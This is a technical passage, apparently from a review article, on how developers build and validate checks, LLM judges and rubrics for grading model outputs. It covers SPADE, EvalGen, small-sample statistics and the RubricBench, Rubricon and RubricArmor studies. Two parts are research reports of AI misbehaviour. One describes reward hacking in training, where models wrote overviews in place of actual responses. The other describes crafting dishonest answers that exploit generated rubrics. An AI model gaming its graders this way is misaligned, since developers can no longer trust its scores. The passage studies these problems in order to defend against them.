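Inconsistent grades can still mislead a developer. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model to the first round of ratings and used it to pick AI-generated ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the score of the idea that hadn't changed rose by 0.44 points, so the higher score doesn't show that the selection improved. They recommend repeating some items in every round. Developers could easily do this by mixing a few old outputs in with the new ones and checking whether they get the same grades.

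People also change their grades when they learn more about an output. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a model's responses over two weeks of ordinary use, and some revised their ratings after running the code or trying the recipe they had been given. Their criteria may not have changed. Spending more time reading a recipe doesn't give a grader the information that comes from cooking it.

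### Choosing between code and a judge

All nine EvalGen participants wanted both code checks and judges. They generally preferred code for formats, counts and specific phrases that an output had to include or avoid. They preferred judges for criteria they called "fuzzy" and for those that needed outside knowledge. Checking whether an entity is well known, for example, would need outside knowledge.

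Some choices had more to do with convenience. One participant picked a judge whenever no Python function came to mind immediately. Another sometimes liked judges because they are less likely than code to fail an output over an unexpected format. That helps if the format doesn't matter, but it could hide a fault if another program has to read the output.

Even the limit for a simple word count may depend on what the outputs look like. One participant said they would choose it by plotting the word counts of a batch of outputs and looking for unusual groups, such as long, rambling answers. Code could then apply the limit.

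Several participants wanted to read the candidate code and pick the best function themselves. One said this would be quicker than having EvalGen choose, since they already had an implementation in mind. Another would read about ten lines of code, but would judge anything longer by its results. All the participants could program, so people who can't may well feel differently. Reading the code also doesn't guarantee that people will catch mistakes, as the 86 programmers who misjudged incorrect assertions showed.

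Participants found judges harder to trust than code checks, mainly because they could edit code more easily. This was true even though EvalGen's code checks were more obviously out of line with what they wanted. Their trust seems to have depended more on control than on accuracy, but Shankar and colleagues don't report which kind of check agreed better with the grades. Three participants doubted that judges would work in a live product. One asked whether keeping the checks up to date would mean repeating the whole process.

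Five participants thought software could assess some criteria, such as word count, better than they could, so they didn't trust their own grades on those. Several wanted to concentrate on the criteria that went to a judge. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once and asked to grade one at a time. Anthropic similarly recommends an isolated judge for each criterion, though this is advice rather than a measured result.

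How strict a check should be depends partly on where it runs. Some participants wanted checks to screen outputs before users saw them, where a false failure could trigger a rerun and a delay. Another wanted only a daily email with results from a sample, where reading about a false failure takes only a moment. One participant asked for a separate false failure limit for each criterion, because some requirements "must absolutely pass" and others can sometimes fail.

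Participants in the Attune studies had similar wishes. One wanted a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5, and another was baffled when the same prompt produced a different spread of scores. They also disagreed about how to combine criteria, and two of them wanted methods that don't fit the simple "and" rule. The surgeon wanted nested conditions, since altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury, and the teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points.

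Judges may be less common outside such studies than the EvalGen volunteers' interest suggests. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on language-model products for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system and forming an impression, and 14 described turning observations and feedback into explicit criteria. Only three actively used judges, and one rejected them as an untraceable "black box". The interviews are more than a year and a half old, so the use of judges has probably grown since.

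One of the 19 participants had developed a routine much like EvalGen's option to grade first. He noted what he liked and disliked in outputs, turned the notes into criteria, and gave them to a model. He found the model most useful when it pointed to specific strengths and weaknesses, and he made the final decision himself. Another, who worked on legal research, complained that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't show which of several possible failures occurred. A third avoided that problem by tying every test to a written requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.

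## Choosing a set of checks from a few graded outputs

A generator can easily write more checks than a developer wants to keep. SPADE wrote 416 checks for the nine applications on which Shankar and colleagues tested it, from 15 for a statistics tutor to 106 for a fashion startup's outfit suggestions. Many overlapped. For example, an application that reviews code changes got five checks for whether the review was clear and concise. Other checks crashed, or required an exact phrase that no output contained.

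The developer has to pick a subset of the candidate checks, using a sample of graded outputs as the guide. Under the "and" rule, one check that rejects every output makes the whole set useless. This happened when Shankar and colleagues ran all the candidates together, and the set flagged every output, good or bad.

### The smallest set that is good enough

SPADE looks for the smallest set of checks with coverage of at least α and a false failure rate of at most τ, both measured on the graded sample. The developer sets both limits. If α = 0.6 and τ = 0.25, the set must flag at least 60% of the bad outputs and at most 25% of the good ones. Smaller sets cost less to run and are easier to monitor.

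Suppose a developer has graded two film notes as bad (b1 and b2) and three as good (g1, g2 and g3), and has three candidate checks:

| Check | b1 | b2 | g1 | g2 | g3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flag | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B | flag | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| C | pass | flag | pass | pass | pass |

With α = 1 and τ = 0, the set has to catch both bad notes without flagging a good one. B is excluded because it flags g1, and neither A nor C catches both bad notes alone, so the answer is {A, C}. If the developer raises τ to 1/3, B becomes acceptable and the answer changes to {B}.

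The objective counts only the number of checks and ignores false failures within the limit τ, which is why it gives the second answer even though {A, C} makes no mistakes on this sample. A developer who would rather run an extra check than lose a good note needs to set τ low.

### The integer program

To solve larger cases, Shankar and colleagues write the problem as an integer linear program, which asks for whole numbers that make a total as small as possible while obeying a list of linear constraints. Outputs have the index i and checks have the index j. Two sets of numbers are known in advance. The grade yᵢ is 1 if the person marked output i as good and 0 if bad, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if check j passes output i and 0 if it flags it. The solver has to find the rest, all of which are 0 or 1:

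| Variable | Meaning when it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| xⱼ | Check j is in the chosen set |
| wᵢⱼ | Check j is in the set and flags output i |
| uᵢ | The set catches bad output i |
| zᵢ | The set wrongly flags good output i |

```
minimise    Σj xj

subject to  wij = (1 − Mij) · xj       for every output i and check j
            ui ≤ Σj wij                for every bad output i
            Σi ui ≥ α · (number of bad outputs)
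            zi ≥ yi · wij              for every output i and check j
            Σi zi ≤ τ · (number of good outputs)
```

The constraint on u prevents the solver from counting a bad output as caught when no chosen check flags it. The constraint on z forces z to 1 if any chosen check flags a good output. A good output that five checks flag still counts as only one lost output.

In the small case, choosing B alone sets u to 1 for both bad notes, so coverage is 2/2. It also forces z to 1 for g1, which gives a false failure rate of 1/3. That rate violates the last constraint when τ = 0 and satisfies it when τ = 1/3.

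The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for a large family of notoriously difficult problems. The proof uses one of them, set cover, in which you are given groups of items and must find the fewest groups that together include every item. Each item becomes a bad output, and each group becomes a check that flags exactly the outputs in that group. With α = 1 and τ = 0, the smallest set of checks is then the smallest cover.

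The 44 candidates for the code reviewer have about 18 trillion subsets, but the solver doesn't need to try them one by one, and it finished in under half a second. The slowest case, the startup's 106 candidates, took 1.2 seconds.

### Why filtering checks one at a time fails

A set of checks can have a false failure rate above τ even when no single check does, because false failures accumulate, as they did with the four film checks. Measuring each check's rate and dropping those above τ would be simpler, but it wouldn't prevent this. According to Shankar and colleagues, a set's rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates, so five checks at 5% each can reach 25%.

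With dozens of checks, the sum of their individual rates exceeds 100%, so it is no longer a useful limit on the combined rate. The fashion startup had 67 checks that each flagged at most 25% of the good outfit suggestions, but together they flagged 88%.

### Subsumption

Another weakness of the smallest set is that it leaves out any check that makes no difference on the graded sample. For example, the solver would drop a correct length check if every graded film note happened to be short.

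Shankar and colleagues use subsumption to protect such checks. One check subsumes another if it flags every output that the other flags. For example, a check that requires a JSON list with at least two elements subsumes one that requires only a valid JSON list, because any output that isn't a valid JSON list fails both. The developer can drop the looser check and still flag the same outputs, but dropping the stricter one would let through a list with a single element.

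The direction of subsumption is easy to get wrong. In the published version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues describe three checks that search for lists of one, two and three expressions of gratitude, such as "thank you", and treat the check with the longest list as subsuming the others. That is right if the output must not contain any of the phrases. If it must contain at least one of them, the check with the shortest list is the strictest and subsumes the other two.

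SPADE's revised program minimises the number of chosen checks plus the number of omitted checks that no chosen check subsumes. Omitting a redundant check now adds nothing to this total, while omitting the length check adds one, the same as including it. The program therefore no longer favours dropping an unrelated check, but it doesn't require keeping it.

Choosing a set of checks also requires knowing which checks subsume others. SPADE asks GPT-4 to list these pairs, and two of the researchers judged 82% of its answers correct on average. They didn't measure how many pairs it missed. Graded outputs can rule out a pair, since a check that passes an output cannot subsume one that flags it, but they can't confirm one. Without graded outputs, selection is easy because it only involves keeping every check that no other check subsumes.

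The drawback is that the set may now include checks that have never flagged a graded output. Their measured false failure rate is zero, but nobody has seen whether they flag the right outputs.

### SPADE on nine prompts

Shankar and colleagues compared these methods on nine prompts with about 75 graded outputs each, roughly 35 of them bad. They set α to 0.6 and τ to 0.25 throughout. The averages here come from their results for the individual prompts.

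| Method | Checks kept | Average coverage | Average false failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every candidate | 416 | 100% | 100% |
| Drop checks that individually exceed τ | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Smallest set with subsumption | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The abstract reports 14% fewer checks and a 21% reduction in false failures compared with simpler baselines, meaning the individual filter. Both figures are percentage points. The share of candidates kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the false failure rate fell from 32% to 10%. The relative drop in false failures is about two-thirds, so the abstract understates it. Coverage also fell by about 7 points, which the abstract doesn't mention.

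The program for the smallest set kept 18 checks across the nine prompts. For onboarding emails it kept one, which searched for phrases such as "reach out" and "need help getting started". That check flagged all 55 bad emails and none of the 43 good ones, presumably because the bad ones didn't invite the customer to get in touch. It would pass an email that included the invitation but got the product name wrong.

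Subsumption gives more sensible sets, but the results don't quite fit the explanation. Dropping a check that a chosen check subsumes cannot change which outputs the set flags. Yet the subsumption method, which always chose a subset of the individual filter's checks, had different coverage or a different false failure rate for six of the nine prompts. Some dropped checks must have flagged outputs that no remaining check flagged, although the results list no such omissions. Mistakes in GPT-4's list may be the cause. In any case, much of the improvement in false failures came from removing checks that weren't redundant, which also explains the lost coverage.

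A more basic problem is that the researchers scored the checks on the same graded outputs the solver had used to choose them. Any set the solver returns will have a false failure rate below 25% on those outputs, because the solver is constrained to keep it there. The test shows that good sets exist among the candidates and that a solver can find them quickly, but it is only weak evidence of how a chosen set would perform on the next 75 outputs. For eight of the nine prompts, the researchers also assembled the inputs and graded the outputs themselves. A developer at the startup graded the outputs for the ninth prompt, which had the lowest coverage (62%).

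### EvalGen against SPADE

EvalGen skips the optimisation and keeps one check per criterion, so the number of checks depends on how many criteria the user lists. Shankar and colleagues compared the two systems on 84 summaries of doctor-patient conversations and 100 product descriptions written from Amazon listings and reviews.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
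|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better with fewer checks, even though it had only 16 grades per task and SPADE had all the grades. SPADE wrote a check for neutral tone that nobody had asked for. To keep bad reviews out of the product descriptions, SPADE searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a language-model judge.

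However, the research team chose EvalGen's criteria and two of its members graded the outputs, so the criteria probably matched the grades unusually well. A developer who is still working out what they want wouldn't have that advantage. The systems also differ in both who writes the criteria and how checks are selected, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

Neither system did well in absolute terms. A coverage of 0.33 means 18 of the 27 bad medical summaries passed, and one of the faults in that task was revealing personal information. For the products, SPADE found no acceptable set at a false failure limit of 10%, so the researchers raised the limit to 40%. Both systems then flagged about 20 of the 51 good descriptions.

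The choice of outputs to grade also mattered. When Shankar and colleagues drew ten random samples of 16 outputs each, the resulting sets of checks varied widely in quality. EvalGen instead uses the candidate checks' results to alternate between outputs that look likely to be bad and outputs that look fine. This gave better sets than random sampling, but its sample no longer represents the outputs as a whole, so the rates measured on it can be misleading.

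### What a few grades can establish

Suppose a developer grades sixteen outputs, eight of them good, and a check passes all eight good ones. Its measured false failure rate is zero. If its true rate were p, it would pass all eight with probability (1 − p)⁸, which falls to 5% when p is 0.31. The developer can therefore conclude only that the true rate is at most 31%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

| Good outputs graded, with no false failure | True rate may still be |
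|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

Coverage has the same problem. EvalGen's medical checks caught 9 of 27 bad outputs, which is compatible with a true coverage of about 19% to 52%. That range is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends for small samples of pass/fail results. Arawjo, who also worked on EvalGen, found in simulations that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, are usually too narrow below 100 items.

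These figures assume that the developer chose the check before looking at the grades. A perfect record is weaker evidence if the developer picked the best of many candidates. A check that wrongly flags 20% of good outputs still has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of passing all eight good outputs. Among 20 such checks, we would expect three or four to pass all eight. If their errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will.

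The remedy is to choose the checks with some of the grades and measure them with the rest. Arawjo insists on this for judges, and says that even an informal change to the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes calls for fresh grades. With only 16 grades to divide, few are left for each step. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes the same trade-off for groups of judges, where each extra judge may add information but also uses up labels needed for fitting and validation.

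### Correcting the pass rate

Even imperfect checks can give a good estimate of how many outputs are bad, provided their error rates are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening to judges. In terms of coverage and false failure rate, it comes to:

- share of bad outputs = (share flagged − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage − false failure rate)

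If the film checks have a coverage of 0.60 and a false failure rate of 0.10, and they flag 25% of new notes, then the estimated share of bad notes is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 30%. The correction changes only this estimated share. It doesn't identify which flagged notes are good, so a service that blocks flagged notes will still block the same ones.

The two error rates are estimated from graded outputs, so their uncertainty carries over to the corrected share of good outputs. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 graded outputs bring the width of the 95% interval below 0.1. But the example is unusually favourable. The judge passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and its observed pass rate is also 30%, so the corrected share is zero and the interval is cut off at that point. With an observed pass rate of 50%, their formula gives a width of about 0.21 for the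 same 200 graded outputs.

A developer could also skip the judge and use the share of good outputs among those graded by humans. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction can beat this estimate only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. This holds even with unlimited outputs to judge. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

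The correction divides by coverage minus false failure rate, which is small for a weak judge, so errors in the numerator are magnified. For EvalGen's medical checks this denominator is only 0.23, which would multiply any such error by more than four. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the denominator can also differ between the models being graded. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in the biology test it confidently favoured the worse model. A developer who switches models should grade some of the new model's outputs before reusing an old correction.

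Arawjo's software uses a different method, prediction-powered inference, which Shankar and colleagues had suggested in the SPADE paper as a way to get more from a few grades. The judge scores every output, a person grades a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall average. The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the person's:

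- effective number of grades = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human grades and N is the total number of outputs. With 30 grades, 1,000 outputs and ρ² = 0.4, the result is about 49, so using the judge is equivalent to having 19 extra grades. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. The software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human grades, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each version being compared. EvalGen's 16 grades are just above the software's minimum, but they aren't a random sample, which the method requires.

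A judge's scores may need correction even when they agree closely with a person's. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses synthetic data, a judge agrees closely with human grades but favours long answers. Its scores show no difference between two prompts, while the corrected estimate puts the one that produces shorter answers 1.4 points ahead on a 25-point scale. Even perfect agreement on 30 outputs doesn't guarantee that the judge needs no correction, as the 9.5% in the table above suggests. As a stopgap, Arawjo adds two invented disagreements to the sample, one in each direction, so that the method doesn't treat the judge as infallible.

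Developers can also grade more outputs of the kinds where a judge predicts human ratings poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that this makes a study more efficient. The film service might grade only a few notes for genre, which a judge rarely gets wrong, and spend most of its effort grading notes for hints about a user's ethnicity or health.

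## Tests of criteria written from the task prompt alone

SPADE and EvalGen use a person's grades to separate good checks from bad ones. A developer with a new prompt and no grades has to rely on the criteria a model writes. Researchers have tested such criteria by comparing them with criteria that people wrote for the same task, and by measuring whether applying them identifies the better of two responses.

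### Direct and candidate-based generation

The simplest method is direct generation: giving a model the prompt and asking it for yes/no questions about a good response. TICK (Cook et al., 2024) is an early example that newer methods use as a baseline. For the film prompt, direct generation would probably produce questions such as "Is the note at most 100 words?" and "Does the note name the genre?" These questions are correct but mostly repeat the prompt.

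*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes candidate-based generation, which instead derives criteria from the ways responses could fail. Four small models of different sizes respond to the prompt, so the responses vary in quality. A larger model then uses these ungraded responses to list possible failures, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. If one of the film notes gave away the ending, the list could include a question about spoilers, which the prompt never mentions.

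The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, write both kinds of checklist for InFoBench, a set of 500 test instructions. They rated the checklists for 50 of the instructions themselves, and GPT-4o rated those for all 500.

| | Candidate-based, rated by people | Direct, rated by people | Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o | Direct, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
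| Objectiveness | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Atomicity (one requirement per item) | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Preferred overall | 56.0% | 38.0% | 51.2% | 40.6% |

The human and GPT-4o ratings point in different directions on comprehensiveness, where GPT-4o preferred the direct checklists, although the researchers describe the two sets as consistent in direction. The atomicity ratings are also hard to reconcile, because people thought that many direct checklists packed several requirements into one question, while GPT-4o gave both methods nearly full marks. The overall human preference, 28 checklists to 19, could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's preference, 256 to 203, is less likely to be, but GPT-4o seems to overlook bundled questions.

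Training a model with each kind of checklist gives a more useful comparison. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to favour whichever of two responses a judge and some code scored higher on a checklist. Candidate-based checklists raised the share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while direct ones raised it only to 72.8%. On InFoBench, both kinds raised the score from 78.1 to about 84.

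On IFEval, a test made of constraints that code can verify, candidate-based checklists raised the model's average from 77.3 to 78.6, but direct checklists lowered it to 75.8. (The paper gives 76.9, but the mean of its four component scores is 75.8.) The researchers suggest that the model had already learned to follow instructions, so it could learn little from questions that repeat the prompt. That would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. The trained models' IFEval scores also varied somewhat by chance, so the decline may not be real.

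Early in this work, some of the trained models wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response. This is reward hacking, where a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task well. To counter it, the researchers added the same handwritten item to every checklist, including those from the better method. The item checks whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

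### Generated against human rubrics on hard pairs

Neither kind of checklist was compared with one written by a person. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. They selected difficult pairs from existing collections. In some, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or has neater formatting or a more confident tone. In others, the instructions are complicated, or judge models had made reasoning errors.

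Two annotators independently wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each instruction, without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only criteria that both supported. Judges then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap in points |
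|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The average gap between generated and human rubrics is about 26 percentage points, a relative gain of about 47% from using human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues also describe the gap as 27%, meaning percentage points.

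Extra compute didn't help Gemini 3 Flash write better rubrics. Its accuracy stayed around 57% when it sampled more rubrics, and letting it refine its rubric made almost no difference. With just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, its accuracy reached 75.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones, one by one. Five generation methods recovered between 26% (TICK) and 54% (CheckEval) of the human criteria. CheckEval starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

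One of the prompts reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rejects a response that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%. In another prompt, a user asks for code that converts every possible SQL database query to the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric rewards a response that admits this isn't realistic, while the generated rubric favours one that falsely claims to cover everything.

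*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests for this weakness with 169 tasks that nobody can complete as asked. The researchers wrote dishonest answers designed to score well on generated rubrics. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, these answers succeeded at least 36% of the time against the rubrics each model wrote, but never against rubrics that followed a prepared statement of which claims the evidence allowed. The exact rate is very uncertain, because three ways of checking whether an answer had exploited the rubric gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% on the same rubrics, answers and scores.

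The gap on ordinary prompts is probably smaller than in *RubricBench*. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead judges, which is why two judges did worse than guessing without a rubric. But a developer who uses automatic grading to choose between two good models will also mostly be comparing responses of similar quality.

### Retrieving rubrics for similar questions

A developer can show a model rubrics that people wrote for similar questions, instead of asking it to invent one. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For each of 300 questions, a judge scored a physician's response once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. Dhole measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means both sets rank the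 responses in the same order.

Zero-shot rubrics, which the model wrote without examples, had a correlation of 0.426. Giving the model twenty randomly chosen example rubrics raised it to 0.466, and giving it twenty from the most similar questions raised it to 0.545. Retrieving similar examples also worked better than training the model on physicians' rubrics, which gave 0.457.

Dhole describes the zero-shot rubrics as generic and under-specified. One question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric includes steps for specific emergencies, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. The zero-shot rubric has sensible criteria on urgent transfer, warning signs and clear steps, but nothing about the cord.

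A more basic fault of the zero-shot rubric is that five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but have negative points. For example, a response loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management" of complications without professional care. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that did everything right would score zero. This is the same mistake as forgetting to reverse a judge's verdict on a criterion that describes a fault.

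The mistake seems to have been common. The physicians' responses averaged −0.035 under the zero-shot rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Random examples raised the average to 0.397, so the model probably learned the scoring format from any examples it saw. Similar questions increased the correlation further, which is better evidence that retrieval supplies useful content.

Retrieved examples made the rubrics more repetitive, typically by pairing a reward for recommending transfer with a penalty for not recommending it, which counts the same point twice. The method also needs human rubrics for related questions, which a developer with a new product won't have. Examples may also help stronger models less. *Rubricon* found no improvement from giving GPT-5.1 expert rubrics from other tasks in the same collection, though it didn't mention selecting the most similar tasks.

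### Repairing a draft with Rubricon

Rubricon tries to find the faults in a generated rubric by running it on sample responses. Before it starts, the developer collects five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments. It then works as follows:

1. **Draft.** A model writes five rubrics independently. For each criterion, Rubricon subtracts the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's. If four of the five strong responses pass and one of the three weak ones does, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon keeps the rubric with the highest average difference.
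2. **Borrow.** The model adds useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
3. **Reread the prompt.** The model splits the prompt into separate requirements and writes a criterion for any that the rubric lacks.
4. **Probe with bad responses.** The model writes deliberately weak responses that the rubric might miss. A reviewer model, which sees the task but not the rubric, lists their defects, and these become new criteria.
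5. **Probe for omissions.** The model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion. The reviewer lists what is still missing from it, and these gaps also become criteria.
6. **Prune.** Rubricon removes a criterion if the difference in pass rates is below −0.10, or if a model decides that a weak or evasive response could satisfy it.

Steps 2 to 6 can then run again on the improved rubric.

Pruning assumes that the strong model's responses are better in every respect. If the strong model tended to write long film notes and the weak one short ones, the weak model would pass the criterion "at most 100 words" more often, and Rubricon would delete the criterion even though it is correct.

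To evaluate the rubrics, the researchers took responses from eight other models, some of them newer than GPT-5.1, and ranked them with both the generated rubric and an expert's. They did this for four collections of tasks with expert rubrics, covering professional, consumer and health questions. The rank correlation between the two orders, averaged over the collections, changed at each step:

| Stage | Correlation with expert ranking | Criteria per rubric |
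|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After borrowing | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After rereading the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After probing with bad responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After probing for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

The strongest competing method, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones, reached 0.393. Simply merging all five drafts reached 0.402 but produced about 103 criteria per rubric, which would make grading more than three times as expensive.

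On two of the four collections, Rubricon received an expert's reasoning or example answer as well as the prompt, and so did the strongest competing method. Rubricon still came first on the two collections without such material, but one of them has only 28 tasks, and the lead there is well within the margin of error.

On the *RubricBench* pairs, Rubricon matched people's choices 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent with no restrictions on how it wrote rubrics, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both figures exclude pairs whose scores were within 0.10 of each other, which made up nearly half of Rubricon's comparisons.

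Rubricon's rubrics did better in training than the rival's. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions with each set of rubrics, then used the physicians' rubrics to score its responses to 500 other questions. The model scored 0.739 after training with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 with the rival's. The advantage remained when two other judges scored the same responses.

### Attacking the rubric

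In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for bad responses that get full marks. In their first example, the rubric lacks a criterion. For a question about the capital of France, it checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia passes. In the second, a criterion is too vague. It requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what the definition must contain, so a response that explains the concept incorrectly passes.

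The RubricArmor system alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it. One model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks. A separate call to the model, without access to the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. The system then revises the rubric, checks that the faulty response now fails, and has a reviewer model confirm that the revision kept the other valid criteria. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

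Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of responses from nine test sets, counting a tie as half right. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt averaged 70.1%, TICK 71.0%, the best earlier method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. The number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria.

Writing out the faulty responses was essential. Accuracy was 71.7%, barely above TICK, when the attacking model only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects.

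In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three small models, while TICK's left two of the models slightly worse than before on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. However, a GPT-4.1 model scored the responses in both training and these final tests, so some of the gains may be specific to that family of judges. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics directly with human ones. They also note that a mistake about whether a defect is real can end up in the revised rubric.

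### Why generated criteria fall short

Missing information in the prompt can't explain the gap in *RubricBench*, because the annotators also had only the instruction. They were better at working out what it implied, for example that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks. Requirements stated in the prompt seem to be a smaller problem. In Rubricon, rereading the prompt didn't change the correlation with experts, while probing with bad responses raised it more than any other step.

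If a film service has a private rule about sensitive attributes that isn't in the prompt, both a model and an outside annotator may miss it. The *RubricBench* gap therefore doesn't include the effect of missing such rules, and rubrics written by a service's own developers may outperform generated ones by more than the annotators' rubrics did.

Lack of knowledge matters a great deal when the task has a correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested five rubric writers, keeping GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. JudgeBench contains questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding with objectively correct answers. Chat-Hard contains pairs of responses in which one departs subtly from the instruction.

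| Rubric writer | JudgeBench, direct | JudgeBench, RubricArmor | Chat-Hard, direct | Chat-Hard, RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.1% | 73.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 87.5% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4% | 86.3% | 72.6% | 78.0% |

On JudgeBench, which model wrote the rubric changed the score by up to 24 points, far more than any repair did. A model that can solve the problem can presumably put the solution in the rubric, so the judge only has to compare the response with it. The models that did best on JudgeBench wrote no better rubrics than the others on Chat-Hard, apparently because knowing more facts doesn't help much in deciding which parts of an instruction matter.

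Another way to supply knowledge is to show the rubric writer a correct answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria from each reference answer to medical and science questions. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote new rubrics for the same questions by combining drafts from several newer models, each of which had seen a sample response. A model trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, while one trained with the old rubrics scored 47.7. The old rubrics already drew on correct answers, so stronger rubric-writing models and more demanding criteria probably explain much of the improvement.

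Vague wording is a problem, as the convergence example shows, but the *RubricBench* results suggest it isn't the main one. Zhang and colleagues rated criteria for strictness and for how necessary they were to the request. About 13% of generated criteria got the highest rating for strictness, compared with 8% of human-written ones, and about 18% got the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10%. For the SQL request, the generated rubric required a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned. That criterion is clear but unnecessary, so rewording it wouldn't help.

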